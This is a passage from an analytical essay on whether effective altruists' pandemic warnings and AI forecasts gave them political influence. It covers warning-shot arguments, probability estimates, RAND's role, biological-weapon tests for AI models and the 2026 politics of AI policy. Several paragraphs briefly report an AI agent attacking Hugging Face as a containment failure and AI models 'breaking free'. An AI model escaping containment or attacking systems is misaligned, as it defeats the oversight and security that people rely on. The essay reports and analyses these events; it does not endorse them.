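Bensinger accepted that governments had done well on some problems, but he considered AI harder than anything they had achieved, including their responses to nuclear weapons, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the millennium bug. He argued that any plan depending on governments therefore needs some sign that effective altruists can make at least one of them perform better than any government ever has. He thought COVID-19 was probably the closest test they would get. If they could not even bring pandemic policy up to the standard of the millennium bug response, he argued, they had fallen far short of what such a plan needs.

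He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky on why nuclear weapons were easier to control. Uranium is not found everywhere, few countries could build centrifuges, and the great powers did not want other countries to have the bomb. A bomb also does not make its owner steadily richer until it destroys the world at an unpredictable point.

This answers the historical examples, but it makes the pandemic less important to the argument. If governments must handle AI better than they have ever handled anything, one would expect them to fail even if they had managed COVID-19 well, and Bensinger wrote that the conclusion hardly needed more data. Someone who thinks modest measures would be enough has no reason to accept his standard. Most advanced computer chips, for instance, depend on suppliers in a few countries, so a handful of governments might be able to control AI without a worldwide agreement. The underlying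 disagreement is over how hard it is to make AI safe, which pandemic policy can't settle.

The AI researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah had a different objection. They had never expected a warning shot to work mainly through governments. They hoped that it would persuade AI companies to take the danger seriously and put more people on safety. Two other commenters tried to estimate the chance that a warning shot would make the difference:

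| Step | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People are ready to respond well | not estimated | 50% |
| They can get the response carried out | 80% | 35% |
| The response is enough to avert disaster | 70% | 5% |
| **All of these** | **under 5.6%** | **0.7%** |

The steps do not match exactly, since Larsen was thinking mainly of AI companies and Lifland of any plan the movement might prepare. Both numbers are quick guesses. But Lifland gave the lower number even though he thought warning shots likely, because he doubted that any response would be enough. One of Soares's colleagues was more pessimistic and guessed that an early warning shot would be four times as likely to do harm as good. Frightened governments might pass rules that slowed careful developers more than reckless ones.

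### The argument after four years

When Soares wrote, one reader asked whether new limits on gain-of-function research within a year would change his mind. The limits took almost four years. The United States banned federal funding for the most dangerous work in July 2026, about six and a half years after the outbreak began. "Approximately nothing" is therefore no longer a fair description of the policy response, and the timing fits the view that reforms need six to ten years.

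But the ban is not the kind of response Soares thought AI would need. It covers only one country's public funding, and specialists who had long wanted stricter rules thought it was badly designed. A disaster can evidently move a government to drastic action without giving more influence to the people who understood the danger. Time has not helped with funding either, since American preparedness budgets stopped growing after the first few years.

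The American government acted on AI without waiting for a disaster. Joe Biden's executive order came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared. Donald Trump revoked it, but his administration has also intervened. According to *Fable and Mythos are back* (Kahn, 2026), it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and had lifted them by early July 2026, without creating transparent rules for later releases. One of Soares's critics had predicted that governments would be more likely to act on AI than on pandemics, because they saw AI as a matter of national security and could use tools they already had, such as sanctions.

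Possible warning shots have also arrived. *Preparing for a warning shot* argued that such events looked more likely than early writers on AI safety had assumed, and that almost nobody was planning for them. By August 2026 an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, discussed the attack as a containment failure and found deep flaws in the leading laboratories' security and in the government's oversight of them. That month the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

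Officials did react, and to something far smaller than a pandemic, so Soares was too pessimistic about whether they would. His pessimism about the quality of their response is better supported, since the response was improvised and largely hidden from the public.

### Jason Matheny and RAND

If the pandemic raised the standing of biosecurity experts, some of that standing might have passed to AI safety through people who work in both fields. Jason Matheny is the most prominent of them. He has a degree in public health from Johns Hopkins and a doctorate in economics, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny* lists early jobs at Oxford and at the Center for Biosecurity (now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security). He later ran IARPA, which develops technology for American intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a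 Georgetown University think tank that works mainly on AI.

He had moved from biology to AI before COVID-19. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. Under Biden he held three White House posts at once, all in technology and national security. The pandemic may have made his background in biology more useful, but he was already an obvious choice for them because he had led IARPA and sat on the AI commission.

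RAND made Matheny its president in July 2022 (RAND (2022)). One of his priorities was to prevent technological disaster, and RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) describes a career spent anticipating dangers "from synthetic viruses to artificial intelligence". In 2023 RAND, which Open Philanthropy supports, received a $17 million biosecurity grant, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's first large grant to the Johns Hopkins centre. RAND also helped prepare Biden's order on AI that year. Matheny was still its president in April 2026 (RAND (2026)).

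RAND's reputation has also made AI risk somewhat more respectable. In October 2026 the journalist Josh Marshall wrote that he did not consider the people raising the alarm about existential risk reliable narrators. He accepted that the risks might be real but was not sure whom to trust about them. A friend then sent him a RAND report on the subject. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall admitted that he could not follow many of the report's assumptions but found its proposals sensible. The report recommended that developers show new systems are safe before building or releasing them, and that accountable public institutions take part in the decisions. RAND had the credibility to persuade him because of decades of work for the government, which began long before effective altruism existed.

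### Biological weapons as a test for AI

Biosecurity has given AI safety a concrete risk to test for. The leading AI companies now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. SecureBio, one of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantees, also evaluates these risks.

The tests are meant to measure how much further a person would get with an AI model than without one. Sceptics point out that a chatbot can't run experiments or discover anything new about a virus. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there is still a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and having to search for the pieces and probably failing. Specialised biological design tools present another problem because they can propose new proteins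 and predict a protein's structure, which used to take months or years of laboratory work.

Biological misuse is a practical focus for AI policy because officials already understand it. Governments have treaties against biological weapons and staff who work on them, and virologists can write questions to test how well a model answers in their field. A test for whether an AI system might one day resist human control is much harder to design and to explain to officials.

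Biosecurity gave AI safety specialists a plausible danger to measure, and AI brought biosecurity the money and political urgency that had faded after COVID-19. But none of this required anyone to have been right about the pandemic, since virologists who had never predicted one could have written the same tests.

### Whether the AI forecasters have earned trust

Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and was dismayed that so many people there talked about AI. He wrote that this focus might distract the movement from the world's poor and from animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews called that view plainly wrong. He had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if AI really mattered so much. He now thinks such institutions are bad at predicting the future or have little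 reason to try. He cites how unprepared businesses were for COVID-19, but not the movement's own pandemic warnings.

Matthews's evidence comes from forecasts about AI. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford's predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were very accurate, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews expected it to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews now trusts this community much more, but he remains extremely sceptical of its boldest forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

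Sceptics draw their reply from the argument over whether LessWrong saw COVID-19 coming early. One EA Forum reader complained that people treat "EAs predicted X" as a single credential, although the predictions varied greatly in subject and precision. The reader wanted similar scrutiny of AI, cryptocurrency and other supposed successes. Someone who had known the movement since about 2009 replied that most such claims, especially about AI, were selective memory or stories put together afterwards.

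Matthews has a partial answer, because his three forecasters wrote down specific predictions in advance. But he picked them after seeing the results and did not count the movement's failures. He also discloses that he works for Coefficient Giving, a funder with an obvious interest in the reputation of AI forecasters. Most importantly, the forecasts concern how fast AI would advance. Someone can be right about that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill people, just as the Global Health Security Index was right that the world was unprepared but wrong about which countries would do best.

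The blogger henryaj suggests in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that foresight may have done harm. henryaj compares early effective altruists to virologists, who were right that viruses are dangerous but whose experiments may have caused the pandemic. Some of the effective altruists who correctly predicted that AI would be powerful helped make it so. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train one much larger model on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, though many colleagues doubted it would work. henryaj concedes that others might have done the same without them. The comparison with virologists is uncertain, since nobody has proved that the virus came from a laboratory.

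### Who had access in 2026

The White House's work with AI companies that August is the clearest sign that people who worry about AI risk were heard in government in 2026. Amodei and other AI company leaders had been warning about the technology for years. But it was the companies that had the access, and they also wanted to keep their federal contracts. Tucker reported that large technology firms were pitching ideas for doing so.

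Advocates who did not build AI fared much worse in the autumn. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures in the administration targeted effective altruism in September. On 16 September, an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*). Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quoted critics who called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The administration evidently thinks the movement has enough influence to be worth denouncing, but it is far from asking for the movement's advice.

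A record of correct predictions therefore seems to have had little influence on these officials. If it had been decisive, they would have favoured people who warned about AI over companies that merely built it. Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to the movement, and its standing had brought it the export controls. Correct forecasts were more impressive to people already close to the movement, such as Matthews and the staff of Coefficient Giving.

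AI's visible progress explains more of the political interest in it than the forecasters' record does. Politicians took up AI in 2023, before any serious accident, because they could see what chatbots did. The incidents of 2026 probably made the talks more urgent, but they were alarming mainly because the systems had become so capable. That progress also confirms what the forecasters predicted, so nobody can separate the two causes completely.

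After 2021, the danger that biosecurity groups warned about became less visible every year, and the groups had no product that the government wanted to buy. AI risk advocates who work at AI companies have both a visible danger and a product the government wants. But *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to these companies to restrain them and that others should take the lead.
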